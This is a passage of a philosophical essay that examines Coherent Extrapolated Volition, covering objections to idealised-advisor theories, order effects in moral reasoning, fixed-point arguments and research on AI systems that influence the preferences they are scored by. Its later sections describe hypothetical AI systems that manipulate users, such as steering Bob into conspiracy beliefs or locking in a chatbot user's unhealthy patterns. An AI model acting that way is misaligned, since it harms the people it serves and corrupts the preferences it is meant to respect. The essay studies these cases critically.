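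The fisherman's contentment may depend on his never having seen a city. If Fred lives as a surgeon before going to the island, he learns what fishing is like for a retired surgeon. Reversing the order doesn't help, because he then experiences surgery as someone who misses the sea. Sobel therefore considers giving him amnesia after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But Fred would then remember the island as someone who has also been a surgeon, a soldier and a monk, which may be so different from living there that he still misjudges it. The process might also drive him mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that stipulating a sane Fred may not help, because anyone similar enough to Fred to speak for him might go mad too.

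Rosati (1995) objects that these theories try to lift people out of their limited perspectives into an unlimited "bird's-eye perspective". Her argument is about personality more than memory. Norlin's (1995) review of her paper illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. This differs from choosing between two flavours of ice cream because each life develops or stifles the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

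Shemmer (2011) states the core of both arguments in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. To compare two ways of experiencing the same event, Fred would have to occupy two points of view at once, but occupying one rules out occupying the other. Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against full-information theories as philosophers usually state them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that a fully informed adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

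Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational. An omniscient person would know from facts about their brain and the laws of nature everything they were going to do, before thinking the matter over. But Baker argues that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something they are already certain they will do. He directs this argument at theories that explain all reasons for action by what an omniscient and perfectly rational agent would choose, and takes no position on narrower theories of a person's own good.

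These arguments are much stronger against complete information than against better information. The 2004 definition of CEV says only "knew more", which a somewhat better-informed Fred satisfies. Yudkowsky's later restatement, "everything the AI knew", is more vulnerable to them because the AI might already have predicted Fred's conclusion, though an engineer could withhold that prediction. Norlin suggests that even Rosati might accept a theory that asked only for all the information a person can take in. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, makes a similar point by singling out the premise that the judge of lives must never err. Without that premise, Fred could use either method and accept some mistakes. For example, one of Sobel's critics proposes comparing lives in pairs and using a points system to settle ties and circular rankings, which would be accurate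 but not perfectly precise.

So the impossibility objection fails against a modest CEV, but a modest CEV still needs a point at which to stop adding to Fred's knowledge. Complete information would have been a natural one. If no such state exists, someone has to decide how much more he should know, and two different amounts may lead to different answers.

Yudkowsky also denies that Fred needs to live all these lives. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he observes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think taking heroin was a great idea. He does not want an AI to treat that overpowering desire as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to model how he would judge possible future experiences, including acquiring new desires, given his current values. This avoids the problem of amnesia because nobody has to forget anything.

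The heroin case is easy because everyone already knows which Fred to trust. Parenthood is harder because parents often say that nobody understands it beforehand, but having children also changes what they want. The AI should listen to the Fred who has children if it counts becoming a parent as learning, and to the Fred who doesn't if it counts it as something that happened to his desires, like addiction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his reply moves Sobel's difficulty into the problem of how to construe a volition, without solving it.

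### Wants that disappear when a person learns more

Muehlhauser and Williamson give the example of someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person already knows the start time, so doesn't want to look it up. If what is good for people is whatever they would want when fully informed, then looking up the start time has no value for anyone.

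The philosopher Robert Shope named this mistake the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. It occurs when someone explains a fact by what would happen under a certain condition, but overlooks that the condition would change the fact itself. Fred's want for information depends on his lack of it, so "if Fred were informed" removes the want it was supposed to test. "Thought faster" can do the same, since a Fred who sees every line of play at a glance may no longer enjoy chess. Sobel (1994), quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the general point that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

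An AI would make this mistake on a large scale if it read "what we would want if we knew more" as what the better-informed people would want for themselves. It would conclude that humanity has little use for schools, libraries or science, because people who knew what the AI knew would have nothing to look up. The mistake does not depend on any unusual facts about psychology.

Railton responds to this problem by making the idealised person an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed Fred knows when the film starts, but he also knows that the actual Fred doesn't, so he wants the actual Fred to look it up. Rosati calls theories of this kind Ideal Advisor theories. The 2004 definition of CEV does not specify whether the idealised people are choosing for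 themselves or advising. Yudkowsky's restatement on Arbital is closer to Railton's version, since it is about what the idealised people would want the AI to do. One could easily add that they should have their actual selves in mind.

Shemmer describes a problem that the repair creates. Someone can want things for another person for reasons other than that person's good. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but for John's own sake. If the informed Fred wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for the actual Fred, we would suspect him of a perverse wish to see the actual Fred suffer, and would not conclude that hard labour was good for the actual Fred. So the adviser must adjust his own wants to suit the actual Fred's situation, and he needs a standard for doing so.

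Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. The same problem arises if he recommends everything he wants for himself except what the actual Fred wouldn't enjoy. That rule, which would have an adviser with a trained palate leave out the expensive wine, relies on an idea of Fred's pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain. The circularity is as much a problem for a programmer as for a philosopher, because code for "benevolent towards Fred" would already have to contain much of what CEV was supposed to find out.

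Shemmer's hardest case is an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. The adviser then wants the actual Fred to convert too, but the actual Fred has no reason to do so, even when he hears about the advice. Shemmer responds by requiring that the advice be reasonable and that it be possible in principle to justify it to the actual Fred, or at least to someone he has good reason to trust. These requirements rule out the conversion and make the account determinate.

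It also makes the account narrower. What the adviser can reasonably want for Fred now depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to him, and Shemmer concludes that this no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by someone's good. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for the same difficulty of explaining a result to the present person. An AI that accepted only advice it could justify to present people would lose the answers beyond their understanding, and finding such answers was one reason for extrapolating. If it accepted all advice, it would have no protection against the convert. Both policies carry out "if we knew more", but they give different advice.

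### Which idealised Fred to ask

Idealising one person may produce more than one adviser, even if each is well-meaning and has a clear standard. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that people's outlooks change over time, so idealising Fred at twenty and at fifty gives two advisers who may disagree. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three responses and find each inadequate as it stands. Choosing the adviser from one moment seems arbitrary. Combining the advisers requires a rule for trading off their views, and even if each expressed his preferences in numbers, there would be no basis for comparing one adviser's numbers with another's. The advisers might all agree, but someone would have to argue that they would. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the objection is just as much of a problem for CEV.

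His "better off dead" objection is that an adviser used to a far better existence might see the actual Fred as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and advise him to die. Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from a known quirk of human judgement: people compare outcomes with what they are used to, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. This already makes their preferences inconsistent, so he thinks the AI has to convert them into judgements of the outcomes themselves anyway. An adviser who judged outcomes that way would not see Fred's life as a loss relative to his own. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to raise Fred to the adviser's level. Both replies are reasonable, but Yudkowsky's requires the AI to assume that one more feature of how Fred now evaluates things is a fault, and to remove it.

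Muehlhauser and Williamson propose to solve the problem of many voices with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Fred, starting at different times and developing in different ways, and appoints some of them to a body that votes and makes trades. The parliament gives a single result, and there is no amnesia because nobody has to live several lives in succession. Muehlhauser and Williamson claim that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections, but they are less sure that it avoids the fourth, that Fred is better off dead.

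The parliament gives one answer because someone has chosen its members and its rules. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise that the choice of members matters. If most of the lives that Fred could lead would drive him insane, they write, appointing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". A reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when nobody accepts one as the final solution to conflicts between people. This objection seems right, although combining different people raises further difficulties, discussed later.

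Muehlhauser and Williamson give a more general defence of CEV. They argue that Ideal Advisor theories must give a clear answer in every case because they try to define what is of value to a person. CEV is only a way for an AI to find out what is of value to people, and it can be approximate, like any other way of finding things out. They add that they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

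This defence requires that there be something for the AI to find out. Sobel's 2009 article discusses an argument for this requirement by the philosopher David Enoch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, so there would be no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if Fred has values that are independent of the parliament, one parliament can be more accurate than another. If his values are only what some extrapolation produces, calling CEV a method of discovery doesn't help to choose between parliaments that disagree.

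By 2009 Sobel was defending idealisation against Enoch. He answers that there is a good reason to idealise even if nothing is good for Fred independently of his desires. Better information lets Fred respond to what an option is really like rather than a false picture of it. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the taster cleanse her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours in case toothpaste spoils the first. They can do this without any view about which flavour she should like best.

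This is a convincing reason for "knew more", but it gives less support to "thought faster" or "were more the people we wished we were", which change the taster as well as her information. The ice cream test also works because the order of the spoonfuls doesn't affect how much she likes vanilla, whereas the order in which she hears arguments about how to live may partly determine what she ends up liking.

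### When the order of arguments decides

In 2008, while Yudkowsky was publishing a series of essays on ethics, a commenter named Marcello argued that even if someone heard all the relevant arguments, the order in which they heard them, and even their mood each time, could influence which ones they came to trust. There would then be no particular reason to expect extrapolation to give a single answer.

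Even someone with perfect information and unlimited time could reach different conclusions depending on which argument he hears first. Suppose Fred accepts every argument he hears unless he already accepts another that defeats it. Argument A concludes that only experiences matter, so strong feelings about anything nobody experiences are mistaken. Argument B concludes that secret betrayals matter even if nobody ever experiences their effects, so theories concerned only with experience are mistaken. If Fred hears A first, he accepts it and rejects B, because he now regards the feelings that support B as mistaken. If he hears B first, he accepts it and rejects A as a mistaken theory.

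Both versions of Fred have now heard the same two arguments. More time doesn't make them agree, because each has a reason to reject the other argument whenever he reconsiders it. Now suppose Fred faces ten questions of this kind, and his answer to one has no effect on the others. Each question has two possible answers, so he could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers. All 1,024 Freds know the same facts and have considered the same twenty arguments.

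The model gives Fred no way to notice that he accepted A only because he heard it first. A more careful Fred might notice this and suspend judgement. If he always did so, he would reach the same result whatever the order, with ten questions left open. But he might instead think that the order was lucky and had spared him from a seductive error. Whether he suspends judgement depends on his views about luck, disagreement and his own reliability, and those views may also depend on the order in which he heard the arguments.

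The improvements in CEV's definition can give different results depending on the order in which the AI applies them. Suppose that Fred wishes he were more forgiving but doesn't know the worst things that Steve has done. If the AI makes him more forgiving and then tells him, he may want to help Steve reform. If it tells him first, he may stop wishing to be more forgiving, and the AI would then have no reason to change him in that way. The AI could apply the three improvements (knowledge, thought and character) one at a time in six different orders. It could instead alternate between small amounts of each, but someone would have to decide the proportions.

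Even one improvement can take many forms. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out that there is no canonical way to scale up a human mind. Fred could think faster because he has a better memory, a longer attention span or more skill in abstract reasoning, and each of these might make different arguments persuasive to him. On Arbital, Yudkowsky counts greater self-control as part of improved self-knowledge, and concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others. Fred could become better at governing himself either by letting his conscience rule his appetites or by making peace with them.

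### Whether reflection removes order effects

The model shows only that order can matter. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for the effect in people with unusually long training in moral argument. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented moral cases in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to larger groups of other academics and non-academics. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices a sixth, in one case by switching the trolley to another track and in the other by pushing a man into its path.

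People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. This result matters most for extrapolation because people use principles to judge new cases, so the order in which they happened to see the first cases can affect their later conclusions.

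*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested whether thinking harder would reduce order effects. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The order effects did not shrink. They were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issues being tested. The same was true of the effect of describing the outcomes of an epidemic as lives saved or as deaths.

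Later evidence is slightly more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases also affected the ethicists, but in some cases the ethicists did a little better than the laypeople.

A pause during a questionnaire is very different from the years of learning and enhanced thought that CEV imagines. None of these experiments shows that an order effect would survive that process, or even last until the following week, whereas the Fred in the model keeps his first opinion for ever. The experiments do undermine the assumption that reflection reliably removes order effects, since the people best placed to remove them did not, even when prompted to try. Anyone who expects idealised people to converge because reflection removes these effects would need other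 evidence, and nobody can run the full experiment.

### Acting only on what survives every path

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that a Friendly AI should act where there is coherence and leave the rest alone. He answered Sobel similarly, writing that CEV was always meant to evaluate a *spread* of possibilities. He thinks there can't be too many voices, only more than the available hardware can model. On this view, the AI should follow a great many paths for Fred and report how often each result occurs, rather than pick one path.

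Using the spread is an improvement because it could pass the test of stability even when no single extrapolation does. A small change in today's air can completely alter the weather a month later, but it barely changes the average rainfall over many possible Aprils. Similarly, Fred's mood on a Tuesday may decide where a single extrapolation ends, while the proportion of extrapolations that end there stays almost the same.

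The AI may also still have something to do, because the 1,024 Freds disagree about ten questions but may all want to avoid being turned into paperclips. They can support the same plan without agreeing on a principle. Suppose Fred would reject a plan only if he had accepted the first argument in all ten pairs. Then 1,023 of the 1,024 Freds support the plan, for many different reasons. The number of different sets of views Fred might end up with is therefore a poor measure of how much an AI could safely do for him.

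The difficulty is that the proportion of paths that lead to a conclusion depends on how likely each path is. Suppose the AI acts on a conclusion if at least 80% of Fred's paths lead to it. What the AI does about each of his ten questions then depends on how often the simulated Freds hear argument A before argument B.

| How often Fred hears A first | Paths that end with A | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
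| 10% | 10% | Acts on B |
| 50% | 50% | Leaves the question alone |
| 90% | 90% | Acts on A |

Fred's brain is the same in all three rows. If the AI were predicting his actual future, it could use the frequencies with which he is likely to come across each argument, since some are more common than others. But CEV concerns a Fred who has much more information than he will ever get, and there is no natural frequency with which he hears arguments that nobody has yet invented. Treating every order as equally likely is not neutral, because the result depends on how one divides up the arguments. If someone presents A in three versions and B in one, Fred will hear a version of A first three times out of four.

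The AI could avoid weights by acting only on conclusions that Fred reaches on every path. In each row of the table, some paths end with A and others with B, so it would not act on any of the ten questions. But the result would then depend on which paths are included. If the AI includes one on which a gifted cult leader talks to Fred for ten years, or one on which he becomes addicted to heroin, hardly any of his wishes will hold on every path, perhaps not even his wish to avoid the paperclips. To exclude such paths, someone has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and learning from damage.

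Some exclusions are easy to defend. Fred already objects to forming opinions through drugs or brainwashing, and nearly everyone agrees with him. A broad set of paths that leaves out the methods Fred clearly rejects might still give firm answers about the worst outcomes. This is the best case for the reply, and it supports the agreement reading of CEV, on which the AI may do very little. Outside those answers, how much the AI does depends on whether the set includes borderline paths, such as Fred spending a year in a monastery or hearing a brilliant lawyer present one side of the case.

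One comment on *Against utilitarianism* sensibly suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. A good account of well-being may leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. The ranking of lives is then a partial order, like the ranking of the pizzas. Rosati's description of Ideal Advisor theories already allows several lives to "tie for best", but an unranked pair is different from a tie. If two lives tie, adding one pleasant afternoon to the first makes it better than the second. If half of the informed Freds prefer the island and half the city, an extra afternoon on the island will probably not change anyone's mind. An AI that must assign every life a number therefore cannot represent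 an unranked pair by giving both lives the same number.

Others, like Yudkowsky in 2004, accept that there may be many answers and don't mind. One defender of CEV on LessWrong imagines a thousand copies of a thoughtful researcher who live together comfortably and discuss what the AI should do until a large majority supports a plan. He concedes that slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different futures, but would be happy with one chosen at random. A random choice is safe only if few of the possible futures are terrible, and nobody has tested whether that is true.

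Another commenter guesses that idealisation is fairly stable at first. Someone twice as intelligent, who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information, might reach much the same conclusions each time. With unlimited resources, the conclusions might diverge, so he would stop the idealisation early. If he is right, a moderate CEV is more definite than an extreme one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the goal were to approach an ideal. But he offers no evidence for this pattern and no rule for recognising when to stop.

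In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks who has the authority to make these choices. His best guess had long been that people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, but he doubts that this view can supply a privileged standard if the idealised versions disagree. People can still decide which processes or hypothetical versions of themselves to trust, and how much. A careful person seems to do the same when choosing a teacher or a book. But they would be making that decision as they are now, with all the ignorance that idealisation was supposed to correct.

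If the programmers choose Fred's paths, the result partly reflects their views about what makes a good education. If the actual Fred chooses them, he may choose badly because he lacks the knowledge the paths would give him. He could leave the choice to a better-informed version of himself, but there are many such versions, and he would first have to choose between them.

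## Whether a definition that refers to itself has a solution

Fred has to choose who chooses for him, and the same problem arises in the definition of CEV, in the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". How people wish to be extrapolated depends on what they know and what kind of people they are, and extrapolation changes both.

Yudkowsky recognised the danger of circularity in 2004. He wrote that nobody can ask what definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, because they would need the definition in order to answer. But a person can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to that wiser version of themselves, and repeat this until the answers stop changing. In his account, the extrapolation has to climb step by step from the current self, because a person's volition cannot "reach down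 like a skyhook" and lift it.

Self-reference is not always a fault. The equation x = 6 + x/2 defines x in terms of itself and has exactly one solution, 12. But x = x + 1 has no solution, and x = x² has two, 0 and 1. To see which of these CEV resembles, write F(d) for the dynamic that people would choose after dynamic d had extrapolated them. The clause then requires a *fixed point*, a dynamic d with F(d) = d. People would choose such a dynamic again after it had extrapolated them. (This treats humanity as making a single choice, which leaves aside the difficulty of combining people.)

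### Two dynamics and four cases

Suppose there are only two dynamics. *Facts first* gives people the information they lack and then makes them more like the people they wish they were. *Character first* makes the same improvements in the opposite order. The people each dynamic produces could choose either dynamic, so there are four cases.

| Facts-first people choose | Character-first people choose | Fixed points |
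|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Facts first | One: facts first |
| Character first | Character first | One: character first |
| Facts first | Character first | Two |
| Character first | Facts first | None |

The clause needs a single fixed point. It would have one if, for example, people decided that a character formed in ignorance is worth little, and so chose facts first however the AI had extrapolated them.

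In the case with two fixed points, facts-first people become hard-headed, character-first people become forgiving, and both are equally glad of the change. Both dynamics satisfy the clause, so it doesn't determine which one to use. In the case with no fixed point, facts-first people regret having judged each other before they learned to forgive, and character-first people regret having forgiven things they didn't know about, so each group wants the other's dynamic. These cases are small versions of the weak and strong objections to CEV, and only facts about human psychology could settle which one is real.

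Extrapolated people might also reject the whole procedure. Yudkowsky says that if people's extrapolated volitions don't want to be put into effect, the system should replace itself with something they do want, or shut down in an orderly way. An AI can obey an instruction to stop without contradiction. A wish never to be predicted by any machine is harder to satisfy, because the AI could discover it only by predicting the people who hold it. Yudkowsky expects the attempt to end early and harmlessly in that case, which seems the best an AI could do, though it would already have violated the wish.

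### What would guarantee a solution

Several conditions guarantee that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's theorem applies when people choose among mixtures of dynamics and their choice varies continuously. Suppose the AI uses facts-first extrapolation with probability p and character-first extrapolation otherwise, and let F(p) be the probability of facts-first extrapolation that the extrapolated people would choose. If a small change in p makes only a small change in F(p), the graph of F is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where F(p) = p. The theorem extends this result to mixtures of any finite number of dynamics.

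Kakutani's theorem applies even when people find several mixtures equally good. It requires that any blend of their favourites is also a favourite, and that a choice that remains a favourite right up to some value of p is still one at that value.

Economists used such theorems long before anyone proposed CEV. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the study of predictions that affect what they predict to work on economic forecasting almost a century ago. In 1954 Herbert Simon used Brouwer's theorem to argue that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it, provided their reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

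Tarski's theorem needs an order instead of continuity. Suppose dynamics differ only in how many further years of education they give people, from zero to ten, and that people with more education never choose less of it than people with less education would. A fixed point then exists even if people's choices jump. Starting from zero, each choice is at least as high as the last, so the climb has to stop by ten. This is the closest match to Yudkowsky's mountain. However, people might be content at both five years and nine, and the climb would then stop at five. And if highly educated people thought they had been happier and wiser with less education, the theorem would not apply.

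These theorems allow more than one fixed point, but a *contraction* has exactly one. A contraction is a procedure that brings any two inputs closer together by at least some fixed proportion. For example, if people given x years of education would choose 6 + x/2 years, each round halves the distance between any two starting points. Starting from 0, the successive choices are 6, 9 and 10.5 years; starting from 40, they are 26, 19 and 15.5. Both sequences approach 12, so the programmers' starting point doesn't affect the result. Small errors also have only a small effect. If the AI always misjudges people's choice by no more than a month, the endpoint moves by no more than two months. A contraction would therefore pass all three of Hadamard's tests.

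It would also be a very strong claim about people. If an AI idealised them by two different methods, the resulting views about idealisation would always have to be closer together than the methods were. The research on order effects gives no reason to expect this. Even continuity is doubtful, since changing one character in a computer program can completely change its behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks a bird chirping in the programmers' window could have a huge effect on humanity's destiny.

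All these theorems also assume that people choose another dynamic of the same kind, but Yudkowsky allows them to choose a legislature or a constitution. F is undefined for a legislature that doesn't extrapolate anyone. The AI could reasonably stop there and treat the legislature as the answer, but it would not have found a fixed point.

### A lottery that nobody chose

Allowing lotteries seems to give a solution when each group wants the other's dynamic. If the AI uses facts first with probability p, the resulting people choose character first with probability p and facts first with probability F(p) = 1 − p. This function is continuous and has a fixed point at p = 1/2, where the AI chooses between the two dynamics by a fair coin toss and the resulting people do the same.

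But nobody wished for a coin toss, and people reject whichever dynamic it selects. If the coin lands heads, the AI starts with facts when it extrapolates people, and they then want it to start with character; if it lands tails, the reverse happens. The fixed point shows only that the two rejections occur equally often.

Game theorists also use random choices to find solutions, but with better justification. A good player of rock-paper-scissors can choose at random because each move is equally good against an opponent who does the same. Facts-first and character-first people are not indifferent between the two dynamics. They would want the lottery only if they ranked it at least as high as either dynamic.

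After learning that their preferences run in a circle, both groups might decide that a coin toss was the fairest way out. The lottery would then be a real solution, because it would be a third dynamic that people still choose after it has extrapolated them. But that would be a discovery about people, and the equation F(p) = 1 − p gives no evidence for it.

### Starting somewhere and repeating

Yudkowsky starts with one dynamic and applies F repeatedly, rather than searching for every fixed point. He calls a dynamic's ability to rewrite or replace itself *renormalising*. If the programmers start with d₀, CEV is whatever the sequence d₀, F(d₀), F(F(d₀)) and so on converges to. This gives a single answer in the case with two fixed points, but only because the programmers' choice of d₀ determines which one.

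Repetition may also fail to settle. If the AI starts with a 30% chance of facts first and F(p) = 1 − p, the sequence alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although 0.5 is a fixed point. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found the same behaviour in machine learning. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, studies models whose predictions change the data, so that the owner has to keep retraining them. In one example, the only stable model is at 0, but retraining from anywhere else ends up alternating between 1 and −1. In another, the data respond to the model with a sudden jump, so no stable model exists and retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0.

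Engineers can often stop such flipping by making the system change more slowly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps. An AI that moved only halfway towards the chosen mixture would go straight from 0.3 to 0.5, the lottery that nobody chose, and stay there.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starts may lead to different self-consistent ends, but first suggests that a CEV could survey the possibilities to see whether one is obviously best, by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. However, the AI also needs a dynamic to extrapolate the philosophers. If philosophers extrapolated facts-first prefer the facts-first end, and those extrapolated character-first prefer the character-first end, the same disagreement remains within a smaller group.

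Yudkowsky also proposes that the initial dynamic extrapolate far enough for people's wishes to cohere, try a different order of evaluation if that fails, and give up if that fails too. This is a sensible limit on searching, but if both orders would give coherent results, the AI would adopt the result of whichever order it tried first. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at the whole project, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Searching through many solutions for one that especially suited the programmers would be gerrymandering.

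He addresses the remaining choice with an ethical argument. Programmers can't avoid making a huge difference, he argues, since even "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but they can avoid being jerks about it. That may be enough to justify starting somewhere, but it doesn't make the endpoint unique.

An endpoint can be self-consistent without being good. Suppose a program reads a potted plant's leaves and always decodes them as "keep reading the leaves". This is a perfect fixed point, and so is a dynamic that turns people into its devoted followers. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an analogous mathematical example, in which methods for finding stable models settle on the one with the greatest loss. Yudkowsky excludes the plant by requiring a satisfactory start, but someone has to judge what is satisfactory before the procedure begins.

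### When the AI changes the people it serves

An AI could work through all these rounds in simulation before doing anything. Once it acts, it creates another loop by changing the people whose volition defines its goal. Yudkowsky wants CEV to look ahead for losses that people will predictably regret, but CEV's own output will be one of the major forces shaping that future. He was still "pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" this creates when he wrote the 2004 paper, which does not solve it.

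Such a loop may have no solution. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred will want a banana tomorrow if he doesn't get it and won't if he does, so an AI that tries to match what Fred will want is wrong whatever it does. Yudkowsky counts this as muddle, but Fred need not hold contradictory wants at the same time, since each appears only after a different action.

The opposite case has two solutions. Suppose people come to love playing the piano if they are given one, and never miss one otherwise. An AI that hands out pianos will find that everybody wants one, and an AI that doesn't will find that nobody does. This is more worrying than the banana case because nobody will complain about either policy.

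An AI may also do better by its own measure if it influences people than if it only matches them. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a *stable* model, which best fits the data that result from its use, from an *optimal* one, which has the smallest error once its effect on the data is included. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. A prediction of 75% is then exactly right. But a prediction of about 83% has a smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Similarly, an AI that maximises people's satisfaction could gain by making them easier to satisfy.

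Perdomo and colleagues also prove a condition under which repeated retraining always converges to a stable model. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so retraining is a contraction and converges to the only stable model. When ε is small, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

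This condition is discouraging for CEV, because a superintelligence would have enormous influence on people. The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, but people remember the first time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a suboptimal model stays in use while its owner keeps retraining. A bank might tolerate that, but if CEV learned this way, people would have to live through each round.

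Even if the process settles, it may do so by reducing variety. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* notes that language models trained repeatedly on generated text can lose part of the range of the original data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar effect in recommender systems, whose suggestions feed back into their training data and make users more alike. On the agreement reading of CEV, an AI that had made people more alike would have more agreement to act on.

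### Which Bob should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an AI that can change what people want. Their model is an ordinary decision problem, except that the person's reward function, which scores the AI's actions, can change at each step, partly because of those actions.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to show them to him, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want it always to show them to him, even if he later stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so they call the case *normatively ambiguous*.

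Scoring each step by what Bob wants at the time rewards the AI for influencing him. The first exposure loses 100 points, but every later one gains 100 because Bob has changed. The best policy over three or more steps is therefore to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every step by what he wants at the end gives the AI even more freedom to change him.

Most people will think that the original Bob should judge. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one in which the AI offers music lessons that Bob dislikes until he has had some. The numbers don't distinguish learning from manipulation, so someone has to add that distinction.

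### Fixing people at one moment

An AI could avoid the loop by taking its goal from people as they are before it acts. Let V(x) be the extrapolated volition of people in state x, x₀ their state before the AI acts, and x(a) their state after it takes action a. The AI would try to satisfy V(x₀) rather than V(x(a)), which depends on its own action.

Yudkowsky's theory of ethics on Arbital fixes the meaning of "right" in a similar way. When a person uses the word, it refers to the extrapolated volition of their brain at that time, treated as a logical constant that stays the same even if the brain changes. If a drug later made the person want to murder people, murder would not become right in the sense they had meant.

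Fixing the moment of extrapolation also helps with the banana. The AI extrapolates from Fred as he is today to work out what he would prefer for tomorrow, given that he will be annoyed either way. He may prefer getting a banana he doesn't want to being indignant all evening. If he has no preference, that is ordinary indifference and involves no loop. But fixing the moment does not settle which dynamic to use, so F may still have no fixed point or several.

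The harm depends on what the AI holds fixed. If it holds people's current opinions fixed, it may prevent those opinions from improving. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages these patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. They call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically relearning his preferences may not help, because someone the AI has kept in one state may ask to stay in it.

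Fixing the people whom the AI extrapolates is less restrictive than fixing their opinions. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. An AI that fixed their opinions would pursue such deaths forever, but one that extrapolated them might find that they would give up the ideal after hearing more arguments. CEV would include that moral growth while still starting from the same people.

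It would still leave out growth that nobody could predict from the starting point, such as the effects of new experiences, the views of people not yet born, and decisions that could go either way. The AI is supposed to keep options open for such decisions, and Yudkowsky expects people's CEV to change as they make them. But by then they will have been living with the AI, so their CEV will again depend on the AI that is supposed to follow it.

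One way to combine the two is delegation. People extrapolated from today might want the AI to listen to their descendants, provided that it had not manipulated them. The descendants' wishes would count because today's volition included that wish, which avoids a circle. But the people extrapolated from today would also have to define manipulation, and Bob's case shows that the structure of the problem alone can't provide the definition.

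The AI could instead use what people would have come to want if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up any improvement the AI could help people make. Arbital's objection is that in a thousand years without the AI's help, everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their own brains.

Fixing the goal doesn't stop the AI from changing people either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his present ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one against his later wishes. They list CEV among the objectives that judge everything by one "correct" reward function, and warn that any such objective can have this result. CEV has some protection, since a Derek who "knew more" would know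 he was going to hate being a poet. But if he still wanted to be one, the goal would be well defined and pursuing it would still make the later Derek miserable.

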